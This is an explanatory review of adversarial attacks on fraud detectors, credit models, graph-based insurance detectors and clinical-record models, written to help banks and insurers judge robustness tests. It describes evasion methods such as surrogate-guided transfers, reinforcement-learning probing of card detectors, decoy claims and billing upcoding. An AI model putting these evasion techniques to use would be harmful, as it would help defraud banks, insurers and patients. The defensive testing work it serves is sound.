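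The more transfers a thief makes, the more likely the detector is to catch at least one. In this test the surrogate let through about 12 of the 20 planned transfers for each victim. If each of the 12 had independently had a 63% chance of passing the detector, all of them would have passed less than 1% of the time. But 7% of the attacks went undetected, so the detector's misses tended to cluster on the same victims. The random forest's results for an attacker with no inside knowledge show that a thief who makes fewer transfers is more likely to go undetected.

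| Plan for each victim | Victims | Evasion rate | Attacks detected | Most the attackers could take | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 transfers of €2,500 | 80 | 63% | 93% | €4 million | €0.65 million |
| 10 transfers of €10,000 | 160 | 60% | 84% | €16 million | €2.72 million |
| 5 transfers of €15,000 | 320 | 62% | 68% | €24 million | €8.08 million |

The evasion rate hardly changes from row to row, but the share of attacks that escape rises from 7% to 32%. A bank that tracked only the evasion rate would judge the three plans equally dangerous.

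Carminati and colleagues describe the three plans as aiming for the same total, but the numbers of victims and amounts they give multiply out to €4 million, €16 million and €24 million. Much of the apparent advantage of a few large transfers comes from that difference. The attackers took 16%, 17% and 34% of what they could have taken, so the last plan did do better, but by a factor of two rather than twelve.

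The paper defines money lost as the number of accepted transfers times the amount of each. This includes transfers accepted after the bank catches one, and it doesn't subtract money the bank recovers. By this definition, losses for the random forest in the 20-transfer test should be about €1.47 million (58.5% of €4 million submitted, 63% of that accepted), but the table gives €650,507. The gap is large for detectors that caught many attacks and almost disappears for logistic regression, which caught none. A count that stopped at the first caught transfer would produce this pattern. The averaging might too, because the evasion rate weights every victim equally while the losses add up all the transfers. The cause is unclear from the paper, so the losses are better for ranking the detectors than for estimating what a bank would lose.

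The attacker with full knowledge does not always steal the most, although the paper uses those losses as an upper bound. With five transfers per victim, the fully informed attacker stole €7.7 million against the random forest, while the attacker who knew nothing stole €8.1 million. The researchers had tuned the fully informed attacker never to be caught, so it passed up transfers that a less cautious attacker would have tried.

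The test differs from a live bank in several ways. Both sets of records came from the same bank, so the test can't show how well a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would work. The plans take €50,000 to €100,000 from each victim, more than many accounts hold, and the attacks did not have to get past fixed rules such as a daily limit. The researchers left out customers with fewer than five transactions. They also did not compare false alarms, so the random forest, which resisted the attacks better, may also raise more false alarms. They did not retrain the detectors during the attack, but they warn that a bank which retrains on transfers it has accepted could learn from frauds it missed, which would turn evasion into poisoning.

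### Learning from each refusal

Few card thieves have malware on the victim's device or a leaked set of bank records. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack for someone who has only stolen cards. They divide the features of a payment x into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The attacker controls x_c, such as the amount. The attacker knows x_k but can't change it, for example the brand of the card. The rest, x_u, is unknown, and consists mainly of aggregated features from the history of the card and of the *terminal*, the merchant's end of the payment. The detector returns f(x) = 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it. Over T payments the attacker tries to make this sum as large as possible:

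Σ (1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u))

The sum is the number of accepted frauds, including any from attempts the attacker makes while still learning. Most attacks on image classifiers send many trial inputs first and are scored only on the final one. By contrast, a card thief may lose a card if a transaction is refused, and the supply of cards is limited. The thief therefore has to decide how many cards to use for learning what works and how many to save for exploiting it.

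FRAUD-RLA uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. A small neural network takes the known features as input and produces a bell-shaped distribution over the controllable ones, with a centre and a spread. The program draws values for the controllable features from that distribution, submits the payment, and receives 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the network so that payments like the accepted ones become more likely. The program is still exploring while the spread is wide, and mostly submits payments similar to those already accepted once it narrows. The network also learns which combinations of values are likely to be accepted. For example, a large amount may pass at a jeweller's but fail at a petrol station.

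Lunghi and colleagues tested the FRAUD-RLA attack on simulated card payments, a public set of real European card transactions from September 2013, and three artificial classification problems. The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected any payment with a value among the 10% most extreme. They compared FRAUD-RLA only with *mimicry*, an attack that draws payments resembling genuine ones. Mimicry had access to a sample of genuine transactions, an advantage FRAUD-RLA lacked.

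The two detectors' results on the simulated payments differ sharply. Each figure is the average evasion rate from the start of the attack.

| Detector | Features out of the attacker's control | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Card and terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
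| Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Card and terminal history | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The rows in which the history is out of the attacker's reach best match the situation of a real card thief. In those rows, the attack weakened the random forest far less than the neural network. The random forest missed 18% of ordinary fraud and, after 4,000 attempts, 28% of FRAUD-RLA's transactions, two percentage points more than with mimicry. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary fraud and 97% of FRAUD-RLA's transactions. One plausible reason is that a network adds up weighted features, so the right amount can outweigh a suspicious history, whereas a tree tests only whether the amount is above or below a threshold.

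The random forest was more vulnerable on the real transactions. With half of the features fixed and another quarter unknown, FRAUD-RLA succeeded against it 69% of the time, compared with 35% for mimicry. But to protect cardholders, the data's publisher had replaced all the features except time and amount with statistical combinations of them. The researchers therefore chose at random which columns the attacker controlled, so it is unclear what the 69% implies for a thief who controls the amount and the merchant. On the artificial problems, the random forest sometimes resisted the attack completely. In the easiest one, with three quarters of the features out of the attacker's control, FRAUD-RLA succeeded about 3% of the time or less against the random forest and 96% of the time against the network.

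Lunghi and colleagues say that their attack needs much less knowledge than earlier ones. It needs no training data, surrogate model or access to the victim's history, but it does need many attempts and an immediate answer to each. When the attacker controlled every feature, the attack on the random forest succeeded in 45 of the first 300 attempts (15%) and 3,000 of 4,000 (75%). Between the 1,000th and the 4,000th attempt it succeeded about 88% of the time, slightly better than mimicry. A thief with only 1,000 cards, however, would have done far better with mimicry.

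The cost of learning might not deter a well-supplied gang. At the invented prices used earlier, $20 for a card and $200 for a successful purchase, the first 300 cards would cost $6,000 and bring in $9,000. If each successful purchase brought in only $50, the gang would lose $3,750 on those cards.

The experiment is also easier for the program than a live attack would be. The detector never changes, and it judges each payment separately, so a burst of similar frauds at one shop doesn't make the next one look more suspicious. The data contain equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, and a detector trained on such data would need a different threshold at a bank where fraud is one payment in a thousand. Lunghi and colleagues list further obstacles, including features that are categories rather than numbers, limits on how often a thief can pay without raising an alarm, and answers that arrive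 late because a person reviews the case. They conclude that FRAUD-RLA poses no immediate threat to real systems. It is more useful as a test a bank can run on a copy of its own detector, using the bank's real list of what a thief controls.

### Attacks that carry over to another kind of model

A surrogate helps an attacker only if the payments that fool it also fool the bank's detector. Researchers call this *transfer*. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported that 94% of its altered fraudulent payments transferred from a logistic regression to a random forest, although the two models work quite differently.

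They used the same public card data from 2013, with 284,807 transactions of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack, a standard one from image recognition, moves every feature by the same small step ε in whichever direction most increases the model's error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the model's error on the record x, and ∇ₓJ describes how that error changes as each feature changes. An attacker can apply the formula directly to logistic regression, which has such a gradient, but not to a random forest, whose output jumps at each split. Attacking the forest requires transfer, which means reusing records altered to fool another model. With ε at 2.2, the share of frauds that the logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Larger steps did not lower it further.

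The 94% is 34 of 36 transactions, a sample so small that sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%. Those 36 had already fooled the logistic regression. The test data contained about 98 frauds, and the researchers altered the roughly 90 that the logistic regression had caught, so the 34 that fooled both models are about 38% of the altered frauds. How the random forest would have scored the other 54 is unknown. Its performance before the attack is also uncertain, because one table shows it catching 95% of frauds and another shows it catching all 96.

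Carminati and colleagues found much weaker transfer in a side experiment with a neural network. They altered aggregated features directly, as an insider with access to the bank's systems might, and the two best methods fooled the network 98% to 99% of the time. Only 16% of the altered frauds fooled a random forest trained on the same data and features. The two studies differ in their data, starting model and which transactions they counted, so 94% and 16% aren't directly comparable. They do show that a bank can't rely on a published transfer rate. It has to train a plausible surrogate and measure the rate on its own detector.

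Neither number measures what a thief could do. In the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues print in full, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moves by 2.2 seconds. Anyone could make those two changes. The other 28 changes are to the blended features, which a thief can't enter directly at a web shop. The thief would need to find a real payment that produced all 28 new values at once, and such a payment may not exist.

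### Detectors that score linked accounts

The detectors so far score one payment at a time, with some history attached. That makes it hard to see a mule network, in which each account may look normal on its own. A *graph-based* detector represents accounts, cards or claims as points, called nodes, and connects those that share something, such as a phone, an address or a recipient. A *graph neural network* then scores each node partly by its neighbours. In a simple version, each layer of the network computes

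h_v = σ(W · mean of h_u)

where the mean runs over node v and its neighbours, h_u is the current description of node u, W is a table of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's score reflects its neighbours' neighbours as well.

Averaging suspicion across linked accounts helps to find gangs, but a gang can exploit it to hide. If three linked accounts each have a suspicion of 0.9, their average is 0.9. If the gang then opens six accounts that look honest, at 0.1 each, and links them to the three, the average falls to about 0.37 without any change to the original accounts' own activity. Detectors built for fraud try to prevent this. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN choose which neighbours to count, and GAGA sorts neighbours into groups before combining them.

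In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) tested how well such detectors withstand groups of fraudsters working together. Their attack program, MonTi, adds new nodes to the graph so that the detector classifies the gang's existing fraudulent nodes as honest. Earlier programs added nodes one at a time, but MonTi designs all the new nodes and their links together, within a fixed limit. The attacker can see the whole graph and some of the labels, and tests the attack on a surrogate model.

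The first of the three main datasets links 16,488 news articles that the same people shared, the second links 45,900 restaurant and hotel reviews, and the third links 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed insurer, 1,264 of them fraudulent. None of the datasets contains payments. The table shows what share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes each detector missed before and after the attack, when the surrogate was a plain graph network.

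| Detector | Fake news | Fake reviews | Medical insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

The insurance detectors held up much better than the others. The attack did more damage there when the surrogate was the same kind of network as the target, but even then the three specialised detectors missed only 21% to 35% of the false claims. Plain graph networks collapsed under the same conditions. Two of them went from missing 28% and 17% to missing practically everything, and a third from 14% to 61%. An insurer that buys a graph-based product should therefore ask which kind of network is inside it. (MonTi was usually the strongest of the attacks that the researchers compared, though an older program did marginally better against PC-GNN on the insurance claims.)

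The attack would also take a lot of work. In the insurance test, a gang had on average about 5.5 false claims to hide, and the average budget allowed about 19 new claims with 130 links between them and the rest of the graph. Each new claim would need a patient, a provider and a plausible diagnosis. The study measures only whether the original claims escape detection, so an attack could count as a success even if the insurer caught several of the 19 decoys and worked back from them. A thief who drains an account faces the same problem if a single transfer is caught.

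Choi and colleagues also report that larger gangs are more dangerous. On the news data, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for the smallest groups and from 55% to 99% for the largest. However, they count a group's direct neighbours as well as its members when measuring its size, and they let the attacker add more nodes as that size increases, up to a cap. The extra nodes may therefore explain some of the difference.

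The assumption that matters most for a bank is that the attacker can see the graph. Unlike reviews and news posts, a bank's links between accounts, devices and recipients are private, so a gang knows only the links its own members created. A bank could make the test more realistic by giving the simulated gang only those links.

### Card testing

The best-documented probing of payment systems in practice is much simpler. In *card testing*, criminals submit small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. In the variant called *enumeration*, they use automated guessing to find valid combinations of card number, security code and expiry date, according to American Banker's *Visa threat report highlights NFC relay attack*. Digital Transactions (2026) calls enumeration a reconnaissance stage.

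Criminals may test a card with a small payment long before they steal from it. Visa (2025) distinguishes a slow phase, in which it looks for compromised accounts on criminal markets and among tested cards, from a fast phase, in which criminals try to turn the accounts into money. A bank that looks only at the final purchase would miss the earlier test payment.

Recent figures suggest more attacks but smaller losses. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses tied to enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, and Visa's network blocked 13% more separate enumeration attacks. The report gives no totals for either, and Visa credits its own defences for the improvement. An older Visa estimate, in PYMNTS's *Visa Adds Generative AI-Powered Tool to Combat Enumeration Attacks*, put the fraud losses at $1.1 billion. According to CSG Forte's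 *Beat the numbers game* (2025), card testing hits roughly 45% of merchants worldwide, but CSG Forte sells payment services and attributes the number only to reports from fraud teams.

Card testing works partly because no single company sees all of it. FIS's *Fighting card enumeration fraud* points out that the attempts spread across merchants, payment processors, card networks and the banks that issue the cards. A shop may see hundreds of tiny payments on different cards, while each issuing bank sees only one or two.

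These figures don't show that criminals probe fraud detectors, since a refusal for a wrong security code reveals information only about the card. But card testers already have the many cards, automated submission and quick answers that FRAUD-RLA requires. They would only need to vary the amount, time and merchant instead of the card number. Like the small first payments in an investment scam, a successful test also gives the card a history with the merchant, which can change the score of a later theft. A bank can test for this by adding one or two small accepted payments before each simulated fraud and checking whether the detector then misses more of the frauds.

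## Limiting a robustness test to records an attacker could submit

A test with altered records helps a bank assess its risk only if an attacker could have submitted those records. An altered record is a *feasible record* if it meets two conditions. First, it must follow the rules of the data, since ordinary software can reject a payment whose card is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard before any model scores it. Second, the alterations must be limited to fields the attacker controls. A borrower can overstate an income but can't edit the credit bureau's file.

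Carminati and colleagues met both by letting the attacker choose a transfer's amount and time and then computing the other features. Many other attacks alter the finished list of features directly, so they need explicit rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) sorts these rules into three kinds. The first keeps some fields, such as date of birth, from changing. The second limits a field to a range or a list, so an age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120. The third links fields, for example by requiring total debt to equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

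### One attack, run four ways

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much a test's result depends on how the test handles these rules. They trained a small neural network on each of four public datasets and attacked each network with CAPGD, a ten-step method. Each step moves the fields in whichever direction most increases the model's error. No field may end up more than 0.1 from its starting value, on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation of a numeric field.

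The unconstrained version of the test has no other limit. A second version takes the same altered records and discards any that break a rule. In the third, the program repairs the record after every step and continues from the repaired record. The fourth also uses a *mask*, which blocks changes to fields outside the attacker's control. One formula covers a step of the last version:

x_next = R(L(x_now + m · Δ))

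Δ is the list of changes the attack proposes. The mask m has a 1 for each field the attacker controls and a 0 for every other field, so multiplying Δ by m cancels the forbidden changes. L keeps each value within 0.1 of the original, and R (the *projection*) repairs the record. Removing the mask means setting every entry of m to 1. The unconstrained attack does this and also leaves out R.

For loans, R enforces the rule that the monthly instalment must match the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

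instalment = A · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.4308 / 0.4308, or about $332, where 1.4308 is approximately 1.01^36. Suppose the attack lowers the amount to $9,500 and separately lowers the instalment to $300. The correct instalment for $9,500 is about $316, so a filter would discard the record. The repair instead replaces $300 with $316, and the attack continues.

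For card types, the repair step R sets the largest value in the group to 1 and the others to 0, so 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard becomes Visa. Under the published formulas, a Visa payment starts at 1 for Visa and 0 for Mastercard, and an attack with a limit of 0.1 can move these values only as far as 0.9 and 0.1. R then always restores Visa, so the simulated attacker can never switch to another type of card, although a thief with several stolen cards could.

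### Why the mask helps one attack and stops another

The table counts the decisions that changed on valid records, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Filtering afterwards | Repair at each step | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack changed thousands of the loan model's decisions, but nearly all of those records failed the filter, so the model looks almost perfectly safe after filtering. They failed because the attack changes the instalment independently of the other fields and almost never produces the correct figure by chance. An attacker who fills in an application form doesn't have this problem, since the lender calculates the instalment.

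The mask reduces the number of successful attacks on the payments but raises it by more than a third on the loans. With repair alone, 73% of the changed loan decisions were valid, so the attack changed roughly 2,830 decisions in total, about the same as with the mask. The other 27% broke rules that the instalment repair doesn't touch, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The mask freezes fields that come from the credit bureau, so the attack can no longer break such rules. It still changes almost as many decisions, because the fields a borrower fills in are enough to change them.

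On the IEEE-CIS payments, 47% of the changed decisions were valid with repair alone, which implies about 198 changed decisions in total. The mask cut that to 4.3 because the attack had depended on fields that Zeng and colleagues' simulated thief can't edit.

The 4.3 isn't enough to conclude that such a detector is safe. A mask allows only two kinds of field, those the attacker sets and those that stay fixed, and aggregated features are neither. A thief can't set a card's 30-day total directly, but every payment the thief makes changes it. FraudBench treats each record separately and keeps a random 10% of the data, so it can't reproduce this effect. A bank can do better with its own records by applying the mask only to the raw features and recalculating the aggregated ones after each change, as FraudBench does with the loan instalment.

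PR-AUC, which measures how well the model ranks the rare cases, gives a different view of the same attacks.

| Data | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Repair at each step | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

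About 20% of the loans defaulted, so a model that scored them at random would get roughly 0.2. The loan model does worse than that under attack, even when the attacker is limited to records they could submit. For both payment datasets, the unconstrained attack greatly exaggerates the damage. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate or understate the risk, so a bank can't assume that the true risk is always lower than the test shows.

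The scores after filtering are harder to interpret. On IEEE-CIS, no altered record passed the filter, yet the published PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as without an attack. With no altered payments left to score, this number must describe unaltered ones. Zeng and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of the model's robustness. A supplier could quote such a score in good faith as proof that attacks have no effect.

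### Frauds accepted and honest customers refused

FraudBench counts every record on which the model's decision changes, including honest cases that the model newly flags as fraud. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of the changed decisions were frauds that the model newly accepted, which is the number a bank would want.

Judging by the paper's figures, the second group is probably not empty. After the 10% sample and the split into training and test data, the Sparkov test set should hold about 26,000 payments, of which roughly 156 are fraudulent. In a separate experiment with another attack, the neural network changed its decision on an average of 163 payments. The network is unlikely to have caught all 156 frauds before the attack, so some of the 163 were very probably honest payments, and a card thief gains nothing when those are misclassified.

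Another problem with the loan counts is that altering an application may change the correct decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's status from employed to unemployed. Only one field changes, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a model that refuses the loan is right. Similarly, someone who asks for $9,500 instead of $10,000 may be slightly more likely to repay. This makes loan default an imperfect stand-in for fraud, since a stolen card remains stolen whatever the thief buys with it. The limit of 0.1 keeps most changes small, however, so this problem probably doesn't account for much of the 2,832.

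The limit is a poor measure of what an attack costs. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, the attack could change each one by up to $900, whether the loan was for $2,000 or $40,000. Zeng and colleagues call it a first stress test and recommend adding budgets measured in money, such as those Kireev and colleagues proposed.

Some results are fragile because the samples are small. The average of 4.3 for IEEE-CIS comes from only 13 changed decisions across three runs with different random seeds. The fourth dataset, the public card transactions from 2013, has about ten frauds in each test set, and the model's PR-AUC without an attack averaged 0.683 with a standard deviation of 0.189. Filtering made no difference on this dataset because its features are blended, which left no meaningful rules to enforce. The gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 on the loans is far too large to be explained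 by such noise.

### Which model looks safest

The choice of test can also change which model a bank would buy. Zeng and colleagues compared different kinds of model using Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the model's scores. The ensemble in the table averages the predictions of a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network.

| Model on IEEE-CIS payments | PR-AUC, unconstrained attack | PR-AUC, filtering afterwards |
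|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.037 | 0.548 |

On the loans, the best model changes from boosted trees to the ensemble between the two tests. On the Sparkov payments, boosted trees come first in both.

Neither column is a good basis for deciding which model to buy. Random scoring would get about 0.035 on IEEE-CIS, so the unconstrained attack ruined all three models, including the neural network, which scored highest. The filtered attack barely changed the neural network's scores (from 0.433 to 0.432 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.626 to 0.625 on Sparkov), so the filtered column probably ranks the models by their ordinary performance. Zeng and colleagues never tested boosted trees on their own with repair and a mask, because CAPGD needs a gradient and a tree has none. The paper therefore lacks the comparison that would help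 a bank most, between the usual production model and its rivals when attacked with feasible records.

Results for boosted trees also depend heavily on the attack. On the card data from 2013, their PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, and with about ten frauds per test set neither figure is precise. Even so, a bank that had run only Square Attack would have thought that attacks barely affected the model.

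### Attacks designed to keep the rules

CAPGD was already able to follow rules before FraudBench. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, introduced the version that FraudBench uses, and their attack increases

model's error − sum of penalties

where each penalty is zero if the record obeys a rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. Under a natural penalty for the rule about accounts, a borrower with 12 open accounts out of 10 would incur a penalty of 2. The attack also repairs any field that must equal a formula, tries both the original record and a random nearby one as starting points, and halves its steps when it stops making progress. An earlier paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), had already combined repair at each step with a mask. FraudBench's contribution is the comparison. Its 3.7 describes CAPGD with the rules switched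 off, and a tester who used the attack as its designers intended would not get such a reassuring number.

Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of the repair by removing only that step from the attack. Without it, one network's accuracy under attack on the same lender's loans was 30.4% instead of 6.3%, and the other four networks also looked safer than they were. On data about phishing links and intensive-care patients, removing the repair made practically no difference. The repair seems to matter most where one field can be calculated exactly from others, as a loan instalment can.

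CAPGD misses some weaknesses, so the same researchers combined it with MOEVA, a slower method that evolves altered records over 100 generations and keeps those that raise the model's error, stay close to the original and break few rules. The combined attack, CAA, tries CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. The researchers attacked only cases that should be refused or flagged and that the model had classified correctly, which avoids the mixture of errors in FraudBench's counts. They also treated the 19 loan fields that the lender controls as fixed.

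An older constrained attack left five networks' accuracy on bad loans unchanged, at 66% to 70%. CAA cut accuracy to below 8% for four of them, but only to 54% for the fifth. On network traffic from hijacked computers, CAPGD fooled none of the five networks, while MOEVA cut one network's accuracy from 96% to zero. When the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, accuracy fell to zero for two more. A network may therefore appear robust only because the tester stopped early, and readers can't rule this out if a report names the attack but not how long the search ran.

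MOEVA needs only the model's output, so it also works on boosted trees. For a bank that uses trees, it is a better starting point than CAPGD if the bank can accept the extra computing time. Zeng and colleagues list a comparison with MOEVA and CAA as future work.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 neural networks. Among those with ordinary training, it found no relation between how well a network resisted attacks that ignore the rules and how well it resisted attacks that obey them. Both this result and FraudBench's reversed ranking suggest that an unconstrained test can lead a buyer to the wrong model, but TabularBench's evidence is stronger because it covers many more models and uses an attack designed to produce valid records. TabularBench counts invalid records as failed attacks, which is reasonable for such an attack but misleading for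 one that ignores the rules.

TabularBench has large gaps for a bank, though. A search for public, real-world datasets with known relations between fields found only five that were suitable. One covers loans and another intensive-care survival, but none contains card payments. TabularBench also doesn't attack boosted trees. It uses them only as a reference for ordinary performance, where they had the best ROC-AUC on four of the five datasets. More recent work, such as *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), applies CAPGD and CAA to models pretrained on many tables.

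The wider literature offers little more on finance. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies containing 61 attacks on tabular data, 21 of which had public code. Only five of the studies dealt with fraud or credit scoring, while 19 dealt with cybersecurity. Feasibility was the most common practical theme, with 23 studies addressing it. Just one focused on plausibility, meaning whether a record would look right to a person. A record can pass every automatic rule and still make an investigator suspicious, for instance when a high income doesn't fit the applicant's job. Graph-based detectors are no better covered. *The Feature Space Illusion* (2026), by Simonetto, Cordy and others, says that no one has examined how well blockchain fraud detectors resist profit-seeking attackers under real-world limits.

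### What a test report must state

Because so few published tests fit a bank's own system, an assessor will usually have to judge a report from a supplier or an internal team. A credible one states:

- which fields the attacker can set, which stay fixed and which the system recalculates, with a reason for each choice
- which data rules the test enforced, whether it enforced them during the attack or only afterwards, and what share of the altered records was valid
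- what the simulated attacker knew, which attacks the testers ran, and how many steps or queries each attack got
- the limit on changes, in money or effort where possible, and what it allows for a typical record
- how many frauds the testers attacked, how many the model already missed, and how many more it accepted after the attack, at the threshold the bank really uses
- how many honest cases the model newly flagged, as a separate number
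- where the data came from, how old they are, how many frauds they contain, and how much the results varied between runs
- which version of the model the testers used, and whether fixed rules and other defences were switched on.

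## Testing claims and clinical-record models against altered entries

Anyone testing a claims or clinical-record model has to decide whose attack to simulate before listing the fields an attacker can change. A billing clerk picks the codes for this week's visits, while an intruder with an administrator's password might change almost anything. The clerk has the clearest financial motive and already has permission to write in the record.

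### Codes chosen to suit the payer

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that American medical billing already rewarded people for shaping records to suit the payer's rules, and that automated review would tempt them to do it with better tools. Their main evidence is *upcoding*, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it delivered. A subtler example is leaving out an accurate code that would lead to a refusal. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, advised on its website against billing under the code for metabolic syndrome when the patient has obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested using codes for the component diseases, such as hypertension, which would also be accurate.

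In an earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues suggest that upcoding is arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms. That seems right for testing purposes, because the biller changes an input to get a different decision, which is evasion whether or not a computer helped choose the code.

Documented cases are often crude. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a provider who billed a visit before a planned vasectomy at level 5, which implies a complete history, a comprehensive examination and highly complex decisions. The record contained no blood pressure, height, weight or pulse, and supported level 1 at best. In another case, a patient came in for a tetanus booster and the bill listed a diagnosis of back pain, which she denied having.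 A claims model given only codes has little basis for flagging either bill, since plenty of patients have level 5 visits and back pain, but an auditor who opens the chart can see the problem at once.

Estimates of American health care fraud of all kinds are rough. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites figures from 3% to 10% of spending, or just over $100 billion to almost $400 billion in 2019. Ordinary mistakes make upcoding harder to measure. Nasser (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, cites studies that found coding error rates of 38% in anaesthesia and 80% in ear, nose and throat surgery. When errors are this common, one wrong code is weak evidence of intent, so an investigator needs to look for errors that repeatedly favour the biller.

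### Automated review on both sides

According to Finlayson and colleagues, by 2019 insurers were using machine learning to look for fraudulent claims, and some had begun to refuse opioid prescriptions on the basis of risk scores. Such refusals resemble *prior authorisation*, in which a doctor needs the insurer's approval before it will pay for a treatment. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the drug and enters codes or phrases known to get past the model. The doctor gains nothing personally, so a test designed only around attackers seeking personal gain would miss this case.

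Providers also use AI systems, and Nasser describes some that suggest billing codes, look for inconsistencies and predict which claims an insurer will reject. The review is uncritical in places, and accepts one coding company's 96% accuracy figure without question. A program that predicts rejections is effectively a surrogate model, and a hospital can train one on its own past claims. Billers could use it to correct mistakes before they submit a claim, or to find out which of several unjustified codes will pass.

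An invented example shows what that could be worth. Suppose upcoding adds $100 to a claim, and that a clinic caught doing it loses the $100 and pays another $400 in penalties and staff time. If the insurer catches a share q of the upcoded claims, the clinic's average gain per claim is

100(1 − q) − 400q = 100 − 500q

which is zero when q is 20%. An insurer that catches 30% makes upcoding a losing business, at −$50 a claim. If a rejection predictor lets the clinic pick claims of which the insurer catches only 10%, the clinic makes $50 on each, although the insurer's model hasn't changed.

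An insurer can run this test on its own model. It takes claims that auditors have already checked against the charts, replaces the code in each with a more expensive one that a biller might plausibly have used, and counts how many its model pays. It then trains a surrogate on one large hospital's past claims, lets the surrogate choose among the plausible codes, and counts again. The increase shows how much a rejection predictor would help a cheat. (The attack by MonTi on insurance claims tested something else, a gang that submits extra claims to hide the false ones.)

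An altered entry can cause harm beyond a wrong payment. If a patient comes in for a tetanus booster and her record is changed to show back pain, a model that scores opioid prescriptions may later use the false entry.

### A few wrong blood results

Clinical-record models also use measurements, which an attacker can alter by small amounts. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the measurements and hours at which a small error would change a prediction of death in hospital. They wanted to tell clinicians which entries to double-check, but their method is an attack that uses full knowledge of the model.

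They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each of 37,559 records became a grid of 19 measurements over 48 hours, or 912 values. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It caught 81% of the deaths, and 41% of the patients it expected to die did so. For each patient the attack looks for an altered record x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

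max(z_now − z_wanted, 0) + λ · Σ|x* − x|

Here z_now is the network's raw score for its present prediction and z_wanted is its score for the opposite one, so the first term reaches zero when the prediction is about to flip. The second term is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, weighted by λ. This penalty drives most changes to exactly zero, so a few values change rather than all of them changing slightly.

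The attack turned more than half of the correct predictions of survival into predictions of death by changing 3% of the values, about 27 of the 912. Each measurement was scaled from 0 to 1, and no change exceeded 0.15. Sodium, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate had the most influence in changing predictions from survival to death, and creatinine (a marker of kidney function), sodium and lactate had the most in the opposite direction. Temperature had little influence in either direction. Measurements from recent hours usually had the most influence, but the direction of a measurement's effect could change with the hour. In two patients whom Sun and colleagues examined closely, a sodium value that was too high some hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while one that was too high at the final hour pushed it towards predicting death.

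Making a dying patient look safe was harder than producing a false prediction of death. It is also the more dangerous error, because a false alarm mostly wastes the staff's attention.

The test also allows changes that nobody could make in practice. Hospitals don't test a patient's blood every hour, so Sun and colleagues filled the gaps with averages from the same patient's record. No one measured many of the 912 values, yet the attack could change them separately from the real results. A person who altered one real sodium result would also shift the average in every empty hour. A hospital that repeats the test should alter only the real results and then fill the gaps again, just as a bank has to recompute a 30-day total after it changes a payment.

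### Diagnosis codes over many visits

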